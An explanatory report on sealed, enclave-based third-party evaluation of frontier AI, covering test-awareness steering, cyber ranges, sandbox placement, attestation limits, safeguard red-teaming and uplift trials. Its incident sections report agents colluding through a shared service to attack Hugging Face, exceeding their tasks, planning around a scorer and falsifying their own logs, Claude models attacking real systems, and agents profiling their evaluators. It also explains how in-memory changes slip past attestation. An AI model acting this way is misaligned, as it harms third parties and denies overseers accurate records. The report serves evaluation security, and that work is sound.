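Apollo Research also wants developers that suppress test awareness in their own evaluations to give outside evaluators an equivalent way to do so. Evaluators would then not have to find the right steering direction themselves. But if the developer's direction does not work, the model will behave as before, and it will look as if test awareness had not been affecting its behavior. An evaluator could use their own probe to check whether signs of awareness fall when the steering is on. They would also need to try random directions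 of the same strength, since pushing a model's activations in almost any direction can change its score.

### What still has to be built

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the enclave technology as ready for production and the instrumentation layer as a concrete design that someone still has to build and test. Pour Demain has started on this with the speed test and, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma, a demonstration of the design's access controls. But vLLM-Lens works only with the residual stream, so it covers activations and steering but not expert routing or gradients. Gradients will probably be harder to add than expert routing, because the software has to work backwards through the model after each answer, which ordinary serving programs do not do and which takes much more memory.

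The limits on extraction need testing too. A good first test would be to load an open-weight model, give a skilled team the same access an evaluator would have, and pay them to steal as much of the model as they can. This would give developers better evidence of how much they might lose than a theoretical argument does.

The design proposes a pilot facility with a limited scope. A proposal for a European pilot was on the programme at OpenMined and Pour Demain's event in Brussels in November 2026, where three European Commission staff were due to join the panel. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* proposes starting with voluntary pilots and making audits mandatory only once they have proved feasible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place. The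 first voluntary pilot needs a developer willing to load a closed model and let an outsider's program read its activations, because another run on an open-weight model would do little to close this gap.

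## Tool-using agents: a simulated company network and the break-outs of 2026

A model can answer questions, and a program can read its activations, inside a single enclave. An agent also runs commands, and a test of its hacking skill has to include other computers for it to attack. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest such test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The test gives a good idea of what an enclave would have to accommodate.

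### The Zero Energy test

A cyber range is a simulated network in which people or models can practise attacks. AISI built an earlier range, The Last Ones, with about 20 connected machines and a 32-step attack path from first access to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete all the steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

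Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results for three OpenAI models:

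| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. They succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests a high underlying success rate, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time.

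AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results measure the models' ability rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. No active defenders were looking for the intruder or locking the accounts it had taken over, and a setup error gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended. The missing defenders and the extra access both made the task easier than breaking into a well-run company. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of offensive skill should now include active defenders, because models may soon master networks without them. In a sealed test, human defenders would have to watch the network, so they would see much of what the agent did.

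### Scaffold, machines, time and logs

An enclave for a test like this would need to run a scaffold for many hours. When the record grows too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold condenses the earlier part. In one of the 2026 incidents, a Claude model took 1,881 actions, and the scaffold condensed the record twice. The model could no longer read anything the scaffold had left out, so the scaffold can affect the result as much as a prompt can.

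The practice network would probably fit in a large server's memory. Twenty simulated machines with 8 gigabytes each would take 160 gigabytes, and large servers often have several times that. But the network is much harder to package and review than a question set. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as an enterprise network, and a realistic one needs several operating systems, user accounts and working connections between machines.

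AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs at the median length of 15.4 hours would take about 185 hours one after another, and four days have only 96, so the institute presumably ran several copies of the network at once. Each run also needs a fresh copy, because an agent can benefit from what an earlier one left behind. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on a different model's progress. The enclave itself would add only about an hour to a median run, assuming the 6.7% slowdown that McCann-Sayles and Verma measured for ordinary inference with GLM-5.1.

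Run length also matters when an agent fails. AISI has found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability. If an owner and an evaluator agree on a six-hour limit because enclave time is expensive, a model that needs fifteen hours to succeed could fail repeatedly.

The logs may be the hardest requirement to reconcile with confidentiality. A run of 1,881 actions, at 2,000 characters for each action and its result, would produce a transcript of about 3.8 million characters. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 42 hours to read it, so a model owner who wanted staff to inspect every transcript before release would need about one working week per run.

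### Where to put the sandbox

The double-blind pilots used fixed question sets and had no sandbox, so the comparison below is based on how enclaves work rather than on experience of running agents inside them.

| Sandbox location | Who sees the tool calls | What can leave | What an escaped agent reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same enclave as the weights | Neither side, unless the approved program releases them | As little as one score | Possibly the weights, the test answers and the grading program |
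| A second attested enclave | Neither side, unless the approved program releases them | As little as one score, with text passing between the two enclaves | The evaluator's test material, and the weights only through a flaw in the model server |
| The evaluator's own machines | The evaluator | Every command the model writes | The evaluator's network, and anything connected to it |

Running the model server and the agent's sandbox in one enclave gives the most secrecy, but it is probably the least secure option. Memory encryption protects the enclave from the machine's operator, but not from software that has taken control inside it. An agent that broke out of its sandbox and gained control of the enclave's operating system could read the weights as easily as the model server can. The operator's security team would have trouble noticing, because the encryption would also hide the agent's activity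 from them.

The sandbox would also be weaker than usual. Enclaves like the one in the Google test are virtual machines that generally can't run other virtual machines inside them, so the practice network would probably have to use containers, which are isolated groups of programs that share one operating-system kernel. AISI evidently takes the risk of agents breaking out of containers seriously, since it built a benchmark in March 2026 to measure whether they can. Linux containers also can't run Windows, which many company networks depend on. A single enclave would suit small exercises, such as finding a flaw in one program, much better than something like Zero Energy.

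A second enclave can run the practice network while the weights stay in the first. The two enclaves check each other's attestation before connecting, and the model server accepts and returns only text. An agent that escaped its sandbox would then have to attack the model server through that narrow connection. This is a much better barrier, but a model skilled at finding new flaws might still get past it. A realistic network might need a separate enclave for each practice computer. Trask and colleagues describe encrypted clusters of many machines as their next step, so this arrangement is still some way off.

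A sandbox on the evaluator's machines would be the easiest to build. It resembles an ordinary test through an API, except that the owner can't read the traffic. The evaluator can use any operating system, repair a broken tool and watch the agent work. But the owner would have to accept that a version of its model without refusals was sending out complete attacks, and that a dishonest evaluator could use the transcripts to train an imitation. The enclave could send only the model's commands and hold back its reasoning, but then an evaluator who saw the agent contact the wrong computer might not know whether it had done so by mistake.

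An agent can learn about its evaluator without escaping the sandbox. In April 2026, AISI reported on a test of OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had sandboxed on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A developer who later received the transcript would learn these things too.

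Two enclaves seem the best long-term arrangement for a closed model with strong hacking skills. Until someone builds it, an evaluator that needs a realistic network will probably have to keep the sandbox on its own machines, and the model's owner will have to decide whether to trust that evaluator with the commands.

### Live and simulated internet

Real attackers can look things up, download tools and register accounts. An agent tested without internet access may therefore perform worse than it would if a criminal were using it, so evaluators sometimes allow access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access in a cyber test. AISI says the agents in that test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

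Live access also defeats the purpose of a sealed enclave, which protects both sides by restricting output to a few agreed items. Any web request can carry information out through its address, form data or timing. A filter that allows only approved sites offers limited protection, because many useful sites let visitors post things. An agent that obtained a terabyte of weights could send them out over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in about 22 hours, and some agent runs last that long.

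Internet access also lets outside content into the test. A web page can contain text that changes what an agent does next, and the page may be different tomorrow, so neither side can approve it beforehand and nobody can repeat the test exactly.

The alternative is a simulated internet inside the boundary, with saved copies of documentation, a fixed library of software packages and imitations of services such as email. Each agent would need its own copy of the simulation, because agents can communicate through a shared service, as OpenAI discovered in July. A simulation limits what the test can find. If an agent looks for a manual that nobody saved, it fails for a reason that wouldn't stop an attacker. Zero Energy's builders planted no route, so the agents had to find an unintended one, but they could only find routes through systems that the builders had included.

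These losses seem tolerable in a test of hacking skill. They are more serious in a test of whether an agent would attack a real bystander, because the agent's behaviour may depend on whether it thinks the bystander is real. After the incidents, Anthropic simulated one of them. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

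Different simulations can also give opposite impressions of the same model. OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and can go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In its own simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results could be correct because the tests used different situations, but someone who received only the 0% result would be far too reassured.

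### What the transcripts showed at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Each agent had its own sandbox, but the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages, and some agents noticed traces of other agents on it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then used the service as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. It also reports that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.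 OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company had not planned to release.

From the transcripts, METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw could not be exploited in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly.

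As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. If the scores had been all that left the test environment, OpenAI would have seen either failures on impossible tasks, which would have looked normal, or successes that greatly overstated the agents' skill. Neither result would have revealed that hundreds of agents were attacking another company. The problem extends beyond OpenAI, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

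The transcripts also showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as outside their assigned tasks. A few agents held back. A reader's comment on the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes one that saw what another agent was doing, judged it malicious and decided to stay away. An average over all the runs would have hidden this difference between agents.

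But transcripts are imperfect evidence. The agents had researched ways to falsify their own records, again with the scorer in mind, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A sealed test would need a log that the agent can't write to, and preferably a second log from the practice network to compare it with. Encrypting the log or signing it at the end wouldn't correct an entry that was already false when the scaffold recorded it.

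The investigation was also very large for its three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI models to read them. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The models sometimes described plainly deceptive behaviour too mildly. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice after the investigators reported gaps in the data. An evaluator who had to specify every question before the run would not have had those extra visits.

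OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report, and it limited the report to thirty excerpts of the models' raw reasoning. METR's private report to the company had included more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the rest and stated that, except where the report says so, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Some readers on LessWrong objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent. They also pointed out that the investigators couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

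The objection has some merit, especially since METR acknowledges considering how its decisions might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders. Still, OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which contain far more information than a score. A sealed evaluation could similarly let a few people access the full record in a controlled place and release only agreed extracts. A more restrictive version would keep the logs encrypted and let people query them only under agreed rules.

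### Whether Claude believed the setting was simulated

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three on 30 July, and Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth. In the prompt, the models were given a fictional company to attack and told that they had no internet access.

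An outside partner's misconfiguration had left the connection open. Four models broke into real systems over seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The session then ran out of time while the model was preparing another package. A report that gave only scores would presumably have listed this run as a failed exercise.

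In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet simulated. By September it had changed its mind, after several experiments that went beyond reading this reasoning.

Researchers showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but the context of the run seems to have biased its interpretation.

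Researchers also edited what the model had just seen and restarted it from the middle of the transcript. When restarted just before it committed to the malicious package, the model said the target might be real in about 11% of runs, rising to 88% with stronger evidence of a real internet. But it acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. When the researchers included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

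So the model's stated belief did not explain its behaviour very well. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its actions were reckless. It found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading, and its analysis of the model's activations showed only weak signs of a gap between what the model wrote and its internal state.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model first concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. In most reruns it carried on, so it may have stopped only by chance. Any of these runs could have produced the same score, but a developer would need a different remedy for each.

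To repeat these experiments in a sealed test, an evaluator would need the saved transcript, access to the same model and permission to run it again from any point. Keeping the records also matters, because incidents can be found months later. Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, among transcripts that its first search of about 141,000 had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If an enclave had erased everything at shutdown, as the one in the 2024 pilot did, nobody could have discovered the January incident this way.

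### Whether attestation would stop an agent

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help secure tests of more advanced models, but they get an important point wrong about how attestation ordinarily works. They write that if a model tried to change its harness (the scaffold and other software around it), its weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once.

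The enclave hashes its software only when the software loads. If an agent later changes the harness in memory, a new signed report would still contain the original hash. Trask and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an administrator logs in to a badly configured enclave and changes the code after the hash has been sent out.

The launch measurement can't include the weights, because the owner sends them only after checking the attestation. The program inside the enclave could hash them on arrival and again later, but someone would have to write that check and protect it from the agent.

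Some hardware can record later events. Intel's TDX, which the Google test used, has four runtime measurement registers in addition to its launch measurement. Software inside the enclave can add to a register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. To record an event with hash m, the processor replaces the current value R with

R′ = H(R ‖ m)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two values end to end. Each new value depends on all the earlier ones, so an agent can't erase an event once the register has recorded it. AMD's equivalent technology has no such registers of its own, and cloud providers usually add a virtual security chip to do the same job.

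These registers record only what the software reports to them. For example, the operating system can report each program file before running it. This would catch an agent that replaced part of the harness on disk and restarted it, but not one that changed a program already running in memory. An agent that had taken over the operating system could also stop it from reporting.

A changed register also doesn't halt anything by itself. Another program has to request a fresh report, compare it with the expected values and act on a mismatch. The parties could build this by having the model server require a new short-lived key every minute, with an outside service issuing each key only after a successful check. An agent that made a recorded change would then lose access to the model within about a minute. This safeguard is useful, but it isn't immediate and can't respond to unmeasured changes.

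The sandbox raises another difficulty because agents are supposed to change it by writing files, installing tools and altering settings on the practice machines. If every change stopped the enclave, no test would get past its first few commands. The measurement would have to cover the harness and the operating system but leave out most of the sandbox, with a clear boundary between the measured and unmeasured parts.

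Even a perfect version of this check would have done little in the incidents at Anthropic, where the models reached the internet through a connection that was already open and did not need to alter their harness. At OpenAI, the agents left messages using their ordinary permissions for installing packages. In both cases, an enclave could have produced a valid attestation for the faulty setup. Attestation could have helped earlier if the network settings had been part of the measured software and a reviewer had read them closely enough to notice the open connection or the shared service.

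Limiting what the agent can reach would be more reliable protection. The parties could make the harness read-only, keep the weights in a separate enclave and give the sandbox no outside network connection. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which Schnabl and colleagues used for their prototype, have no network connection of their own, only a local channel to the machine that hosts them. The host can also switch an enclave off at any time. But the encryption that protects the test also hides the agent's actions from the host, so a timely shutdown would depend on a warning from inside the enclave, such as an alarm from an approved monitoring program.

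## Human red-teaming and uplift trials

Testing a model by hand takes much less equipment than building a practice network. A person types a message, reads the reply and decides what to try next, so an enclave only has to pass text in and out. The contact between testers and developers is harder to reproduce in an enclave. OpenAI and Anthropic both credited that contact with much of what governments found in their systems in 2025.

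### What government testers had in 2025

In September 2025 the two companies described tests of their systems by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In most of this work, the testers tried to get past a model's safeguards (the filters and monitors around it) rather than measure the most the model could do. But they worked much as capability testers do, and they used models that did not refuse requests.

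In May, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. Testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, which helped them find weaknesses faster. OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately, and it stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts.

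The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. OpenAI also built special test configurations in response to AISI's results. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find attacks that worked on any request, but developing one set off so many alerts that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finishing.

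CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computers the agent was using. The team first thought the flaws were useless to attackers and learned otherwise only through further analysis, so CAISI might have recorded them as harmless if the test had ended a little earlier. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. Anthropic supplied models with protections ranging from none to the full set, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. The testers also used models without refusals to measure capabilities and to score how harmful an answer was. Anthropic gave them design documents, a list of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers.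 Unlike a plain refusal, a score can show a tester that a failed attempt came close.

Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day during critical phases. The company wrote that sustained work let outsiders learn its systems well enough to find more complex weaknesses than they would in a single evaluation. In response to one finding, it restructured its safeguards rather than fixing a single vulnerability.

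The companies had a reason to make the collaboration sound productive, and neither compared it with a shorter test by people with less contact. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the access was deep and included non-public tools, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the joint work, but both statements are short. Still, it is plausible that testers find more when they can see why an attempt failed and ask for a different set-up the following week.

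All of this was voluntary. AISI has no legal power to compel developers to share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

### A conversation the developer can't read

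A tester could talk to a model inside an enclave much as they would through an ordinary chat window. The tester's program would first check the attestation and open an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested software, as in the design by Trask and colleagues.

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a private chat service that encrypts and signs every message and includes a single-use number in each, so nobody can alter a message in transit or replay an old one. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the reply for the tester to read on their own screen.

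Companies already sell services of this kind. Cohere's *Security Model* describes one that aims to hide a customer's prompts and the model's replies from the cloud provider, the serving software, the model's supplier and Cohere itself. So a sealed conversation probably needs less new engineering than any other kind of open-ended test.

It also avoids most of the delays from code review, because the two sides would have to approve the chat program only once. The program could include a menu of configurations like the ones Anthropic provided in 2025, from an unprotected model to a fully protected one. A tester could switch between them without telling the developer which one they were using or why.

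This privacy could be very valuable to a government. A specialist who asks a model about a particular step in making a pathogen may reveal that the government considers that step important. An enclave would let the specialist ask without the developer seeing the question.

Some information would still leak. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* says that the company and its suppliers can see each user's network address, the timing of the traffic and the number of bytes sent. If the developer ran the machines, it could work out when the testers were active and roughly how long each reply was. Since refusals are often short, it might also estimate how often the model refused. The program could hide this by padding every reply to one of a few standard lengths.

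### Repairs without seeing the fault

When an ordinary test goes wrong, the developer's engineers can look at the logs. They might find that the tester used the wrong message format, that the server is cutting off long replies, or that a filter that should be off is still running. In a sealed session, they have only the tester's description of the problem. Some of these faults are also easy to mistake for a lack of ability. A model that gives vague answers about virology may be weak in virology, or its prompt may still contain an instruction to be careful.

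The developer could reduce this risk by supplying harmless test prompts with the replies it expects. The tester would run them at the start of each session and report only whether the replies matched. If they didn't, both sides could review those conversations together, because they would contain no secrets. These checks would catch a wrong format or a low length limit. They would probably miss a filter that only reacts to hazardous subjects, so the program would also need to display which filters were active.

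The testers could also try to reproduce a fault on a harmless task before reporting it. If the model loses track of a long laboratory procedure, for instance, they could test it on a long recipe. This takes time, and the fault may not recur with the recipe.

The weekly exchange between AISI and OpenAI, in which each side's work depended on the other's latest results, would be much harder to preserve. The testers could decide at each meeting what to disclose, but every useful disclosure would tell the developer something about their methods. Hiding the results of safeguard tests has little point, because the testers want the developer to fix what they find. Sealing suits capability tests better, since the evaluator may want to reuse its questions on the next model.

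### Supervising a model without refusals

A sealed session would also prevent the developer from noticing or stopping misuse, because the developer couldn't read the conversation. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to help with a real cyberattack.

Developers already worry about this with ordinary customers. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because it considers this necessary for security, although it expects customers to dislike the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* instead previews an automated system that looks for dangerous patterns across related conversations without letting staff read them. But OpenAI's *Trusted Access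 for Cyber*, a programme for customers who do sensitive security work, does not include zero retention by default, even though its models keep some of their safeguards. A developer that wants records of those conversations will presumably be even more reluctant to let outsiders use an unrestricted model in private.

An automated monitor could run inside the enclave, but it would have trouble telling an honest tester from one trying to steal information. In a test of biological weapons knowledge, nearly every prompt is suspicious by design, and the two testers might send the same prompts and differ only in what they did with the replies afterwards.

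Most of the supervision would therefore fall to the evaluator. It could screen its staff, require two people at each session and have a security officer read the transcripts, or the parties could keep encrypted logs that someone could query later under agreed rules. Developers would have good reason to ask how well these measures worked. Ticong reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs in AISI's 2026 cyber tests. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests and added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls before resuming most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The agents, not the staff, were at fault in those runs, but an evaluator that can't see what happens in its own test will miss both kinds of problem.

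### How much text the testers would take away

Every reply a tester reads is egress. The following example, with invented figures, gives an idea of the amount. Suppose ten testers each read 0.8 megabytes of text a day for 20 working days. Together they receive

10 × 0.8 MB × 20 = 160 MB

or 0.016% of a one-terabyte set of weights.

The example's allowance of 0.8 megabytes a day for each tester is generous. At six bytes a word, that is about 133,000 words, which would take almost nine hours to read at 250 words a minute. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 39 sessions of four hours, in which the most any participant used was 1.4 million tokens. At about four bytes a token, that is 5.6 megabytes over the whole trial, compared with 16 megabytes over 20 days for each tester in the example.

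So reading replies is a very slow way to steal weights. Even if someone had corrupted the chat program to hide pieces of the weights in its replies, extracting all the weights would take 6,250 campaigns of this size.

A competitor could still use the text without the weights, by training its own model to imitate the replies. The 160 megabytes come to about 40 million tokens, or 40,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. The number of answers needed probably depends on the skill and the model being trained, but it can be small. In AISI's auditing game, a single transcript from a stronger model was enough to bring out a hidden ability, though teaching a new ability would probably take more. A set of 40,000 carefully chosen answers on one subject could be valuable to a competitor, and a limit based on the size of the weights would not prevent their use.

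Volume is an even worse measure of hazardous content. Working instructions for a dangerous experiment might fit in five kilobytes, about 0.003% of the text in the example, and a daily limit low enough to block them would block nearly all testing. The evaluator could instead have its staff read the replies in a secure room, on terminals that can't copy or save text. This would make imitation harder, since nobody could leave with 40,000 answers, but a specialist could still remember the important part of a single answer.

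### What an uplift trial measures

Red-teamers are usually experts at getting answers out of a model. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps other people, such as novices with no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use the model and others to work without it, usually with ordinary internet access. Both groups do the same tasks, and the researchers compare the results. If 20% of people succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5.

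Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials and did not form a complete procedure. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

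Of the participants with models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. In cell culture, the easiest of the three, the rates were 68.8% and 55.3%. People with models also got further through the steps of most tasks. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped considerably or not at all.

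Another trial, which used computer-based tasks, found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

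The two results are compatible, because answering a hard question about cell culture is different from keeping cells alive. Both trials used models from 2025, so neither is a good guide to how much current models can help a novice. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. Many participants used the models poorly, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work.

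### Which parts of a trial could be sealed

An enclave could protect only the parts of a trial that happen on a computer.

| Part of the trial | Could an enclave seal it? | Who else would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and consent | No | Participants and an ethics board |
| Conversations with the model | Yes | The host sees only timing and volume |
| Web searches | No | Search engines and websites |
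| Laboratory work | No | Laboratory staff and suppliers |
| Grading of written answers | Yes, if a program grades them | Otherwise, the human graders |
| Grading of laboratory samples | No | Staff and outside laboratories |
| Statistical analysis | Yes | Nobody, apart from the agreed results |

Recruitment is probably the biggest obstacle. Every participant learns the tasks, and those in the model group also learn how an unreleased model answers questions about them. A red team might have ten professionals with security clearance, but Hong and colleagues recruited through universities and social media, and most of their participants were undergraduates. A developer might agree to a trial like theirs, with a public model and harmless tasks. It would be much less likely to let 77 students use an unreleased model that doesn't refuse requests if it couldn't read their conversations.

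The conversations would be fairly easy to host. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so 77 people would send about 1,800, which is a light load for a machine that can serve many users at once. The participants' laptops could check the attestation automatically at the start of each session. But the enclave would have to be available for 39 working days, almost twice the 20 that the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. It would also have to accept photographs.

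In the 2025 trial, participants could switch between models from three companies and compare the answers. To run the same trial with sealed models, each company would have to load its model into an enclave. A trial with only one model would be simpler, but might underestimate what someone could do with several.

Researchers already hide some information from graders. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants submitted their samples to two couriers under secret ID codes, and the team shuffled the two groups' samples together before grading so that the graders didn't know who had used a model. But an outside company sequenced the DNA, and laboratory instruments measured the cells. If the tasks were sensitive, everyone handling the samples would need to be trustworthy, even if the trial used an enclave.

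The statistical analysis would be the easiest part to run inside an enclave. Researchers often register their analysis plan before they see the results. They could also register the fingerprint of the program that will do the calculations, then run that program in the enclave on encrypted data. The attestation would show that they had used the registered program, and the enclave could release the success rates without revealing any individual's work.

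### Threats to validity

In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues asked 16 people who had run uplift studies what could make the results misleading (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). They sorted the problems by whether they threatened internal validity (the model caused the difference between the groups), external validity (the result applies to other people and settings) or construct validity (the study measured what it was supposed to measure). Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the study is better evidence of the problems researchers have met than of how developers would solve them.

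One of those problems is that a model can change during a trial. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name had stayed the same. In both biology trials, participants gained access to new models partway through. An enclave could help, because the approved program could compute a fingerprint of the weights, system prompt and filter settings every morning and start only if nothing had changed. Researchers would then know that everyone had used the same model, which they usually can't confirm through an ordinary API.

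Confidentiality would create other problems, the most serious of which may be a fault that nobody notices. Suppose that 20% of people succeed without a model and 40% would succeed with it, but the server cuts off long replies for half of the model group, who then do no better than people without it. The group's success rate falls to 30%, so the model appears to raise success by half when it would have doubled it. Novices may not realise that a reply is incomplete, and the developer can't see the replies. The researchers would need to read some of the conversations during the trial, because they couldn't simply repeat eight weeks of work with new participants.

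Security screening could also distort the sample, because people who pass a background check and agree to work in a guarded room may differ from the people whose abilities matter to the study. It would also make the sample smaller. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people in each group, expecting success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with 30 people in each group could easily fail to detect that a model is dangerous.

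A secure terminal might also make the model less useful. If participants can't upload photographs, paste text into their notes or move easily between the model and a web page, the trial will measure the combined effect of the model and the terminal. An attacker wouldn't have these restrictions. The secure setting could also affect how hard participants try, since they may take a guarded room as a sign that the model is powerful. Participants in an uplift trial always know whether they have a model, so researchers can't remove this effect entirely, but they could reduce it by putting both groups in similar rooms with the same equipment.

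Readers would also find a sealed trial harder to interpret. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees already complained about how little developers publish. One said they often couldn't tell from a developer's summary whether participants had a day or a week to complete a task. Another warned that a study which finds no uplift on one route to a weapon provides no evidence about the routes it didn't test. A report that gave only the two success rates would omit both the time limit and the route.

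The interviewees proposed giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public could learn the number of participants, the time they had, the model version and the general type of task, none of which seems dangerous to publish. A small group of cleared experts could read the full instructions and some of the conversations, and state publicly whether the tasks were a reasonable test.

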